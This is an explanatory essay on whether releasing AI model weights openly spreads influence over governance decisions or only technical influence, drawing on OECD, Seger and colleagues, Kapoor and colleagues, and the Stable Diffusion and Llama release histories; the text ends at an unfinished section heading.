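# Who holds influence over AI governance decisions when models are released openly

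## What open release is and which decisions it affects

Open release means publishing a trained AI model so that people outside the organisation that built it can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. A developer can instead keep the model on its own servers and let customers send it requests. Both practices are common. *AI Openness* (2025), a policy primer from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that in April 2025 anyone could download about 55% of the generative models that cloud companies sold access to.

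The OECD lists more widely spread influence as a benefit of open release, since a wide community can then shape how AI develops. It is less clear what that influence covers. Adapting a model for one's own use is very different from having a say in whether companies should build and publish such models, or in what the law should require of them. People arguing about openness often conflate the two.

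### What a developer can publish

A finished model comes apart into pieces, and a developer can publish some and hold back the rest.

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Running the model also requires inference code, a program that passes an input such as a question or an image through the weights and returns the output. Outsiders rarely need the developer's code because, as the OECD notes, they can write their own or have a chatbot write it. Anyone with the weights and a description of the model's architecture can therefore run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further to change what it does. Researchers can also examine the model's internals and alter individual weights, which a company's online service does not normally permit.

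The training code is the software that prepared the data and ran the training. Some developers have published it while withholding the weights. An outsider with enough data and computing power could then train an equivalent model, but few have the computing power. If the training data is released, outsiders can search it for bias and for copyrighted or private material. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that rebuilding a model from scratch takes both the data and the training code.

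Research papers also release a method, which can be nearly all a reader needs if the method takes few resources to use. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google Research described a technique for cloning artistic styles but withheld the code for fear of misuse. Eleven days later, one person had reproduced the technique on Stable Diffusion, a public image model, and later published the result. A paper about a large language model is much less useful to a reader without access to a data centre.

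### From closed to fully open

At the closed end, a developer keeps the model entirely to itself, as DeepMind did with its language model Chinchilla. A more open option is access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a hosted model. OpenAI offered GPT-4 this way. The host can monitor requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. With a gated download, the developer sends the weights only to applicants it approves. Meta tried this with its first LLaMA language model in 2023, but Seger and colleagues report that the weights leaked onto a file-sharing network within about a week.

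Beyond the gate, anyone can download the model, and the vocabulary gets contentious. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large industrial democracies, proposed four labels in a non-binding text:

- Weights Available AI: the weights and the code to run them, free of charge, under a licence that restricts use, for instance by country or by purpose.
- Open Weights AI: the same files under an open-source licence, which allows any use.
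- Open Source AI: the training code as well, and the training data, except where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The developer then has to describe the missing data in detail.
- Open Source AI with Open Data: everything, with no exception for the data.

Most people, the OECD among them, say "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence.

RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* sorted 68 prominent models into the G7's four labels in June 2026. It found 28 closed models, 20 with weights available under restrictions, 20 with open weights and none that qualified as open source. RedMonk left out fully documented models, such as OLMo from the research institute AI2, because they do not compete with the leading ones. In practice, disputes over open release are therefore nearly always about weights.

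### The disputed definition of open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to publish the data itself.

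The Open Source Initiative's board set the terms and approved the result. In between, its staff and a hired consultancy, Do Big Good, ran workshops and online groups with more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries, according to the Initiative's own record. The volunteers voted on which components a system must share, then tested the draft definition on real systems. Two Meta employees were in the group that examined Meta's Llama 2, but the model failed, as did Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. OLMo and Pythia, a model from the non-profit EleutherAI, passed.

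The dispute is about training data. The board had insisted that the definition come with examples of existing systems that met it, and Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends software users' rights, thinks this condition spoiled the outcome. Kühn (2024) argues in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training set, so the label overstates what the public gets. Kühn also asks where the novelists, painters and musicians were during the drafting, given that developers train on their work. A defence of the definition on All Things Open, an open-source community site, cites copyright. European Union law lets developers train on protected works but not redistribute them, so a rule that all data must be public would exclude models that developers had trained lawfully. It would also exclude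 any model trained on medical records.

That defence is good, but it covers only data that a developer is not allowed to share. The Open Source Initiative seems to accept this limit. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, its reply to critics, lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide, which goes further than the wording of the definition. The G7 put a similar rule into its own label, in a text that the Open Source Initiative (2026) helped to draft. The Initiative is now exploring revisions to its definition. The European Union's AI Act applies its own legal test.

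### Technical influence and governance influence

Technical influence is the ability to affect what people research, build and adapt. Someone who fine-tunes a public model, repairs a flaw in it or builds a product on it has this kind of influence. Governance influence is the ability to affect governance decisions, which are decisions by a company or a state about who may develop, release or use AI, and on what terms. A person can easily have one without the other. A student whose fine-tuned model gets a million downloads may have no say in any company's release policy, while a legislator who has never worked with model weights can vote to ban their release. Seger and colleagues, who count governance as one of four things people mean by "democratising AI", add that a public with a real say might well choose to restrict access.

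When a developer publishes only a model's weights, without the data or training code, users have limited technical influence because they inherit the original designers' choices as defaults. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) supports this point with figures from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. About 200 models, or 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. A small number of design teams therefore set the defaults for many users.

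Companies and states make different decisions and answer to different people. A company decides what to train, whether and on what terms to publish the weights (the release decision), and when to end support. Its owners, customers and sometimes staff can put pressure on it. A state decides what the law requires, which technology may cross its borders and which projects get public money. In a democracy, voters and courts can hold it to account. A legislature may listen to a group that failed to persuade the company, and vice versa.

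### A hospital downloads a model

Suppose a hospital wants a model that drafts discharge letters from patients' notes. It could buy access to a closed model, but healthcare organisations may consider their data too sensitive to share with third parties, according to the OECD's web article *AI openness*. So the hospital downloads an open-weight model, installs it on its own machines and fine-tunes it on several thousand old letters. Six decisions affect what it ends up with.

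| Decision | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | The developer. If it offers fine-tuning through the API, it can inspect the hospital's examples. | The developer trains the original. The hospital decides what to teach its own copy. |
| Whether to release | The developer. | The developer. The hospital decides only whether to publish its fine-tuned version, within the licence. |
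| What uses to allow | The developer, which can watch the traffic and close accounts. | The developer writes the licence but cannot see what happens. The hospital sets the working rules. |
| When to update | The developer. | The hospital, which also has to find and install the fixes. |
| Whether to withdraw | The developer, which can switch the service off. | The developer can stop offering the file. The hospital decides how long its copy runs. |
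| What the law requires | The state. | The state. |

Downloading the model lets the hospital decide what its copy learns, who on the wards may use it and for what, and when to replace it. These are decisions about how people use AI, so the hospital takes on some of the governing of its own use that a closed developer would otherwise have done. Suppliers of closed models may also offer it better prices and terms, because it can now do without them.

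Organisations that run their own copies of an open model also take on the work of updating them. The OECD observes that they sometimes skip updates because they lack the skill or want to keep a feature that the update would remove. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it, and standard tests often did not detect the change.

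The hospital gains no new say over whether the developer should have trained or published the model, or over what the law requires of the developer or the hospital. It can write to the developer or lobby the health ministry, but it could have done both as a paying customer of a closed service.

"The community" that benefits from open release usually consists of several groups. Developers outside the large laboratories, such as a small firm that the hospital hires to do the fine-tuning, get a model to work on and perhaps a business. Organisations that use models, like the hospital, get control of their own copies. The general public, here the patients, benefits because their notes stay in the building, and their letters may improve. But no row of the table lists a decision that patients make. They can vote for the people who write the law, and the hospital may choose to consult them.

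Counting who took part in something can easily obscure whether the public was involved. The Open Source Initiative sorted the people with a stake in its definition into categories that include licensees (who study or modify a system), end users (who only consume its output) and subjects (whom a system affects without their choosing it, such as someone refused a loan). It estimated that 31% of its volunteers were developers, 46% deployers, 90% end users and nearly all subjects. The categories overlap, so a software engineer who uses a chatbot at home counts as an end user. The figures are probably right, but we can learn very little from them about whether anyone heard from people who do not work with software.

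### Why nobody can recall published weights

A set of weights is a file that can be copied exactly. Anyone who has a copy can run it on a machine with no connection to the developer, alter it, and pass it on. The developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot reach the copies on other people's disks and usually cannot tell where they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review backed by many governments, therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that a developer who discovers a hazard in a closed model can patch the model or withdraw it, so that every user has either the repaired version or no access.

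Releasing the weights also weakens the developer's other controls. A developer can ship filters alongside the weights, but anyone who has the model can easily disable them. A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to learn of a breach and find someone to sue. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though its licence prohibited military use. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, does stay with the released file. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining risk depends largely on whether that training survives when other people train the model further.

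Under the framework, developers should therefore assess, before release, both the model they have built and the versions others might make from it. They should publish the weights in full only if the risk would remain broadly acceptable after someone removed the safeguards. If a developer later finds that it misjudged the risk, the only remedy in the framework is "ecosystem-level responses", which means that everyone else has to defend themselves.

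Deciding whether to release a model openly has become more consequential as models have improved. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model for practical troubleshooting knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. Developers also differ in how much risk they will accept. In mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would have considered too dangerous. The developer most willing to publish therefore decides for everyone else, and a state that wants to prevent a release has to act before the weights are uploaded.

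## The argument that open release spreads technical influence but little say over policy

Companies that publish their models' weights often describe this as democratising AI. The argument that open release gives people little say over policy begins by distinguishing the several things "democratising" can mean. It comes from two 2023 papers, both led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford.

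### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

In *Democratising AI*, Seger and colleagues found that AI companies used the phrase in four ways. Democratising the use of AI means making it cheap and simple enough for many people to use. Democratising its development means helping more people design and build AI systems, which takes computing power, training courses and tools for people who cannot program, as well as models. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely, which governments could do through taxes and companies could do by paying the writers and artists whose work they train on. The paper also describes a "windfall clause", under which a company would bind itself to give away a good part of its profits in any year when they passed an enormous sum, such as 1% of world economic output. Democratising governance means giving more people, including those whom AI affects, influence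 over whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared.

Wider access to AI makes its use, development and profits more democratic, but not necessarily its governance. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, Seger points out that democracies often vote to restrict what people can do, for example by setting speed limits and controlling who may own a gun or buy certain medicines. They might also vote to restrict AI. A system that searches for new drugs can also search for new poisons, and few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running one. A public could reasonably decide to license a handful of laboratories to use it and insist that everyone can get the resulting medicines.

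### Why governance comes first

Seger and colleagues rank the democratisation of governance above the other three kinds. Wider access to AI does good in some cases and harm in others, so widening access does not by itself make a release desirable. In their view, whether a release is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, and a democratic process is a way to find out what those people want and settle their disagreements. A company that says it has "democratised" a model therefore implies that the public would have chosen to release it. If the company means only that anyone can have the model, Seger and colleagues would prefer it to say "broad accessibility".

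The process aims for legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as fair and well considered even if they wanted a different one. It can also stop a single company from risking other people's safety. The paper compares closely competing AI companies to BP and attributes the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill largely to BP's cost-cutting.

This ordering is convincing when a release could hurt people who never asked for it, but less so when the release hardly affects anyone else. If a few volunteers fine-tune a model for a language that no company supports, it seems odd to say that the value of their work depends on a majority's approval. The paper counts constitutional protections for individuals and minorities as democratic processes, so its argument can allow for such cases, but only by treating some access as a right that people have before any vote.

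It is also unclear who should vote. Model weights cross borders in minutes, and no existing electorate includes everyone a release might affect. The paper acknowledges that established democratic institutions apply only to decisions made inside democracies, and gives this as one reason to consider citizens' panels drawn from a whole region or the whole world.

### How the argument reaches its conclusion

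Later in 2023, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues concluded in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that open-sourcing a model advances the democratisation of development most and the democratisation of governance least. By "open-sourcing" they mean making a model freely available, whatever the exact licence.

According to this argument, open release widens participation in development most, because people can study a published model, change it, build products on it and teach themselves how such systems work. It also widens use, since people can adapt the model to needs that its developer ignored, although most users still need somebody to build them an interface. Profits spread a little, because users do not pay the developer and competing products limit what it can earn.

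Open release gives outsiders only limited influence even over how AI is developed. In 2023 the computing for a new foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that others adapt, cost between $10 million and $100 million, and the paper projected that this would rise to billions. Few people outside the large laboratories could afford to build one from scratch. They could find new applications for existing models, but the laboratories still designed the most capable ones. A release can even strengthen the company behind it, because the company can adopt what outsiders build.

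Open-source developers tend to resemble one another in wealth, culture, gender and location, though the authors think they are often better than technology companies at welcoming others. Giving power to this group is therefore different from giving power to the public. Outside developers affect the direction of AI when they choose what to build, and to that extent a release moves some governance influence out of the large laboratories, but people who do not build AI systems gain no influence this way.

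"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" also treats release itself as a decision over which people outside the laboratories should probably have influence. Emad Mostaque, as chief executive of Stability AI, defended the release of its image model Stable Diffusion by saying that the company would rather trust ordinary people than leave a powerful technology to a "centralized, unelected entity". Seger finds this ironic, because a single unelected company had decided on everyone's behalf to give away a system that people could easily modify to make damaging fake pictures of real individuals.

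Their suggestions for democratic governance have little to do with releasing model weights. A company could give a "golden share", which outvotes all other shares, to a trust run by a representative sample of the public. It could also let such a sample elect its oversight board, or ask the public to deliberate on hard questions. A government could require companies to get permission before they release a large model. Most of these would give somebody outside the company a vote or a veto, and they would work just as well for a model whose weights are not released.

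This argument is conceptual, and "least" is a judgement that does not rest on any measurement of influence. The argument also applies equally to closed models. The paper recommends that developers keep some highly capable models closed, at least at first, but a company that does so is also making a governance decision on its own. OpenAI's choice to offer GPT-4 only through an API was no more democratic than Stability AI's choice to publish its model.

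If the public gets a say later, it can still have a closed model opened, but it cannot have a published one withdrawn. That is a reason to wait before publishing, provided that somebody uses the time to ask people what they want; otherwise the company has kept the decision for itself.

### The power to decide how a model behaves

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that openness spreads the power to define acceptable model behaviour by deciding which requests a model will answer and which it will refuse. The paper considers this a serious form of power because people increasingly get information and communicate through these models, as they do through social media, so a model's rules matter to society at large. The developer of a closed model sets those rules alone and imposes one view on everybody, whereas anyone who builds on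 an open model can replace the rules its developer first set.

Control over one's own copy of a model does count as governance influence. A hospital with its own copy can decide, for instance, that the model should discuss lethal doses frankly with doctors. The claim that openness does little to spread influence over governance therefore holds for decisions that bind other people, but much less for decisions about one's own copy.

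Rewriting the rules for one's own copy is very different from having a say in rules that apply to everyone. For example, Kapoor and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned open image models to make sexual images of specific individuals without their consent. The people making the images had gained the power to define acceptable behaviour, even though the individuals shown had no part in the decision. A common rule might help those individuals. Many such models run on a laptop or a phone, and Kapoor and colleagues do not think anyone can feasibly stop them from spreading. They see more promise in cracking down on the specially adapted models and on the distribution of the images, which is a job for platforms and legislators.

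The same problem arises when nobody means harm. Suppose a bank fine-tunes an open model to assess loan applications. The bank now decides how the model behaves, instead of the developer, but the applicants have no more say than before. Kapoor and colleagues think decisions about acceptable behaviour should take account of the people they affect. The bank can consult its applicants when it uses an open model, but it does not have to.

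### The option to leave

The hospital could also bargain for better terms because it had an alternative. Some people conclude that open models put pressure on the developers of closed ones, even if few customers leave. Researchers, for instance, have long complained that they cannot repeat experiments because closed developers regularly retire models. Researchers who download an open model can keep using it, so a closed developer that wants to keep them as customers has a reason to support its old models for longer.

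This argument has some merit, and Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to increase competition among firms that build applications. But competition mostly puts pressure on the terms of sale, such as price, privacy and how long a model stays available. Customers seldom have a reason to leave over whether the developer should have trained the model at all. When they do leave, they usually switch to a model designed by another large developer. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, which is more than most dissatisfied customers could spend to train their own. They also doubt that open models will do much about the concentrated markets for chips and computing power.

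Only customers can threaten to leave, and the loan applicant is not a customer of the model's developer. Customers may also want different things from the public. If customers want the most capable model and the public wants a cautious one, competition makes it harder for a company to do what the public wants. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, worried about an extreme form of this problem. He imagines a team that needs six more months to make an advanced system controllable. If several rivals are close behind, the team cannot take the six months without losing its lead to someone less careful.

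The option to leave therefore gives some people outside a company real influence over it, but only as buyers. Reasoning about markets cannot establish whether this influence has ever changed a company's policy on safety or release.

### Evidence for regulators and voters

Researchers, auditors and journalists who have a model's weights can examine it without asking its developer. Their findings can then inform regulators and voters, who do have a say over policy. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies with open models tend to disclose more about them, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from 2023.

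This seems to be the best of the objections, because the alternatives to open weights let developers decide who investigates them. Seger and colleagues propose in the open-sourcing paper that developers of closed models give selected researchers special access. They concede that companies would probably favour researchers who suit their commercial interests. They also warn of "independence by permissions", in which researchers do honest work but the developer determines what they can study by choosing what to show them. Their remedy is an independent body that decides who gets access. Where no such body exists, publishing the weights takes this decision away from the company, which shifts governance influence even on a narrow definition.

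However, weights give outsiders only limited evidence. Researchers can use them to test how a model behaves, but can learn little from them about the labour and energy that went into it or the harm it does in use. Tracing a bias to its source also requires the training data. Plenty of useful scrutiny does not need weights. Kapoor and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study as an example of outsiders finding what developers had missed. Buolamwini and Gebru found racial and gender gaps in commercial face-analysis software by testing the products from outside.

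Evidence also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that the benefits of outside inspection depend on people having the skills and coordination to use the findings. The public can also inspect the weights only after the developer has made the irreversible decision to publish them. A regulator can use an alarming audit finding when deciding about the next model, but it comes too late to prevent the release of the model audited.

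### What the November 2026 framework offers in support

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, developed the framework. They take the opposite view on governance from Seger and colleagues. Under the label "Decentralized governance", they credit open release with creating more "actors with meaningful influence over how AI is developed, evaluated, and governed".

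The framework makes this claim in one sentence and cites one paper, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports on a meeting that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 for more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. It concludes that openness can bring "culturally plural oversight", but it defines openness as transparent weights, compatible tools and "public governance". It is unsurprising that openness defined this way improves oversight, and the conclusion is not evidence about a company that only publishes weights.

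François and colleagues also list "insufficient participatory mechanisms for communities most affected by AI harms" among the remaining gaps. They think that existing lists of AI risks probably over-represent the views of people who develop AI systems, and that discussions of safety pay too little attention to people who never use a system but whose lives are changed by its decisions. They leave the question of where democratic engagement could improve safety tools to further research.

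The meeting's conclusions informed the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025, so its participants had some influence on governance. They included staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, and also from universities, civil-society groups, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Attending did not require a copy of any model's weights, but Hugging Face, which hosts models, and EleutherAI, which publishes them, would probably have had less standing if all models were closed.

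Open release may therefore increase some people's influence over governance indirectly, by building up organisations and experts that governments later consult. This effect would be larger than the open-sourcing paper suggests, although the people who gain influence are still specialists.

The framework's procedures do not give the public a role in release decisions either. The developer sorts its models into a green zone, where it can publish the weights, a yellow zone, where it should restrict or stage the release, and a red zone, where it should hold back. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's example of good practice. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only when its safety evaluations were complete. Outsiders helped test the model, but Z.AI decided when to publish.

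The framework relies on hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope for oversight once a model's weights are public. People can inspect models and their documentation there, and the operators can introduce checks on who downloads what. This does spread control, but much of it passes from the developer to other companies. The framework's sentence is a reasonable description of who develops and evaluates AI, but the framework would need better evidence to support it as a claim about who governs AI.

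### Opening the research instead of the weights

People argued about whether laboratories should open their research well before they argued about weights. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, describes disagreement about this inside and outside AI safety, and considers it reasonable to fear that a few people will control the most advanced AI and choose its values. Bostrom treats openness as several separate policies, which can shift control to different people.

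| What a laboratory opens | Who gains influence, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Those with computing power and data; if progress depends on one last insight, small groups |
| Safety methods | Outside researchers, who can help to make systems safe |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and others who want to prepare or intervene |
| Goals, plans and governance | Outsiders who want to judge a project before they support or oppose it |

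If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in their computers and data. Anyone with enough money can buy computers, and governments can control them to some degree. Open science would therefore tend to give influence to those who already have wealth and political power, whereas secrecy might give it to whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough.

Bostrom also describes a case in which openness would instead help smaller groups. In a closed world, each group has to make every discovery itself, so a group twice the size has more than twice the chance of finishing first. If all the groups share their ideas and only one insight is missing, each group's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size, and a small group could well find it. Bostrom therefore does not settle whether openness would help or hurt established powers, but he is more confident that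 it makes a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI.

The training costs that Seger and colleagues report suggest that computing power has been the tighter constraint. If so, open research favours the companies and states that can pay for computing power. Published weights partly get around this because the developer has already paid for the training, but recipients would still need their own money to train a successor from scratch.

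Openness about capabilities and plans is the most useful kind for influencing policy. A government that knows what a laboratory's systems can do, and what the laboratory expects them to do next, can see when to intervene, and could even nationalise the project. According to Bostrom, open science and code make intervention harder because they spread the technology across many groups and countries. A laboratory doesn't need to publish any weights to be open about its capabilities and plans, and it could keep its next project secret even if it published all of them. This supports Seger and colleagues. To influence policy, people mostly need information about what is coming and an institution that will listen to them, and releasing weights provides neither.

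Openness about plans would not by itself make policy democratic. Bostrom notes that some people prefer to confine the discussion to scientific and political elites, pointing to the European controversy over genetically modified crops, while others think the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. He does not choose between them. He also observes that a laboratory that can stop being open at any time has not really committed itself to sharing. The same is true of companies that publish weights, since people can keep the models they have but the company can withhold the next one's weights.

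### What would count for or against the claim

According to this argument, open release lets people make decisions about their own copies of a model, but it gives outsiders little influence over decisions that bind others and gives the general public almost none. Counting downloads or fine-tuned versions cannot test this claim, because both sides agree that open release spreads technical influence.

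Evidence against the claim would include a developer changing its release policy or safety rules because of pressure from people who had adapted its weights, or because customers were leaving for an open model. It would also include a legislature or regulator basing a decision on findings that researchers could only have made with the weights. The strongest evidence would be a case in which people who neither build nor sell AI changed a binding decision, and could not have done so if the model had been closed.

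Evidence for the claim would include companies still making release decisions alone, however many people used their models, and governments consulting mainly developers, investors and experts. It would also help if the public, when it did influence policy, did so through elections, courts or citizens' panels, since people can use these just as well when a model is closed.

An open-source organisation that testifies before a parliament may have been influential even without the release, so it helps to know whether it got something it had asked for unsuccessfully before. It also matters who gained influence. If a company with a popular open model persuaded legislators to exempt it from a law, this would show that open release can affect policy, but the influence would belong to the company, and the people who downloaded the model might have had no part in it.

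## Stable Diffusion and Llama: companies that decided alone to release

Stability AI, a London start-up, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, developed two of the first powerful models that the public could download. American politicians objected to both, but only after the weights were public.

### Who released Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion turns a written description into a picture. Stability AI first let researchers request access to the weights and told them a public release would follow soon. From 22 August 2022, anyone could download the model. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits two people with leading the work: Patrick Esser of Runway, another start-up, and Robin Rombach of a research group at LMU Munich, a German university. EleutherAI, the image-data group LAION and Stability AI's own staff supported them.

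A small group of developers from more than one organization therefore made the decision. In a 2024 document, Stability AI says that the Munich group released version 1.0, that Runway released version 1.5, and that Stability AI itself took exclusive control of development in late 2022. Within Stability AI, chief executive Emad Mostaque held most of the power. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that he held the most controlling shares when he resigned in March 2024, and that he described leaving as his own decision.

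Mostaque defended the release as an alternative to control by a "centralized, unelected entity". The New York Times' *Generative A.I. Is Here. Who Should Control It?* (2022) reports his view that the model was a great tool for free expression as long as a few censorious technology giants did not control it. He told Mercury, a financial company that profiles founders, that only "the big tech guys and us" could build such systems. Mercury explains that "us" meant well-funded entrepreneurs like himself. His argument is a reasonable case for having more suppliers, but by his own account the choice was between two small groups.

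In 2023 Mostaque gave the US Senate a better argument, that the public must be able to scrutinise how companies develop AI because it will underpin the economy. Stability AI's *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* summarises this argument. As he was leaving the company, he wrote that "you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI" and called for more distributed governance. He was referring to the ownership of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but the same complaint could be made about his own controlling stake in Stability AI.

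### What users could change and officials could not

A week after the release, the programmer Willison (2022) explained that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run Stable Diffusion at home, and that the licence permitted commercial use. The licence prohibited using the model to break the law, generate false information, discriminate against people or give medical advice. People could also retrain the model to draw things its makers had never intended.

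In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to the White House's national security adviser and the head of its science office that the release of Stable Diffusion was unsafe. In the letter, which Vote Smart has archived, she contrasted the model with OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2, which came with hard restrictions. She urged the officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, and asked what further powers they might need. She wrote again in October about AI and biosecurity, and DataGuidance reports that she cited Stable Diffusion as an example of a model released without proper safeguards.

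Eshoo evidently did not know whether the government had the power to act. Even if it did, people had already been downloading the files for a month, so an export control could only have affected later models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) defended the release and described Stable Diffusion as similar to closed competitors such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. The pictures were similar, but Eshoo was complaining about Stable Diffusion's lack of restrictions.

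Stability AI changed some of the rules itself. Version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released in November 2022, made it harder to produce sexual images, pictures of celebrities and imitations of particular artists. Fortune (2022) presents this as a response to criticism. According to Mostaque, the company had removed sexual material from the training data, but the other changes came from a new way of processing prompts, not from filtering out artists. So the critics, some of whom did not build AI, may have influenced a company's policy. They could have put the same pressure on the developer of a closed model, and would have achieved more, because people who disliked version 2 could keep using version 1.

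Stability AI could not control its own model family either. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION's database, which developers had used to train image models such as Stable Diffusion. The following May, after American prosecutors had charged a man over sexual images of minors, Stability AI said it "did not approve the release" of an earlier version, according to Fortune (2024). This was presumably Runway's version 1.5. David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the University of California, Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that companies such as Hugging Face had still not taken version 1.5 down, according to Axios (2024). Two years after the first release, hosting companies had more say over its availability than Stability AI or Congress.

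Stability AI kept full control over the terms of its new models. From December 2023 it charged businesses about $20 a month to use them commercially, VentureBeat reports.

### LLaMA's leak and the licences that followed

Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and intended it only for researchers who applied. ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak* traces the leaked weights to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak meant that someone outside Meta's management had in effect made the release decision.

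In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee for technology law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the possible harms, and asked how Meta had assessed the risks and whether it was changing its practices (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023). In their press release, they said Meta's vetting of applicants appeared minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

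VentureBeat reported that Meta responded by restating its commitment to open science, and that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The letter had little visible effect on Meta, which published the weights of Llama 2 six weeks later, this time deliberately. The senators could question and embarrass the company, but they would have needed a law to stop it.

Meta also wrote the licence terms. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires anyone who passes the model on to include a copyright notice, and every user to follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence. Very few companies are that large, so in practice the clause keeps Meta's biggest rivals from using the model without its consent. Many developers were building on Llama by this time, but they could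 only accept the terms or use something else.

### Meta stops publishing and starts again

In 2024 Zuckerberg committed Meta to open-source AI. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything, would raise new safety concerns. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted the contradiction, and Fortune (2025) read the statement as a sign that Meta might scale back its releases.

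Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. *Life After Llama* describes it as a pivot away from open weights and as the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division then nine months old. People who had built on Llama could not obtain the new model's weights, and although there were many of them, they had no way to make Meta continue releasing weights.

Meta changed its policy again four months later, in August 2026, when Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay against concentrating control of AI. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him as writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" because the new division was now "up and running". The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under a licence that ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto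 pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) calls permissive.

A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it has 816 billion parameters (individual weights) and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Outsiders can change it extensively. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says it can be fine-tuned on examples or trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Unsloth AI, an outside developer, has published a version converted for use with other software.

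The new licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's because it has "limited commercial terms", though Meta says these let many developers use the model for free. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public. It also tested the model against its own framework for severe risks and concluded that the model had met the thresholds for release. The full evaluation report was to come later. Meta decided to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

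Competition may explain part of the return to open weights. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that businesses were worried about rising AI bills and that Chinese start-ups were leading in open-weight models. If competition did matter, customers with open alternatives helped change a large company's release policy, which would count against the claim that openness gives outsiders no such influence. But Zuckerberg's stated reason was that the new division was ready, and the report does not show that Meta was losing customers. Any such pressure would also have come from rival developers and paying businesses, whereas Meta had closed its models even though users relied on Llama.

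### The unilateralist's curse

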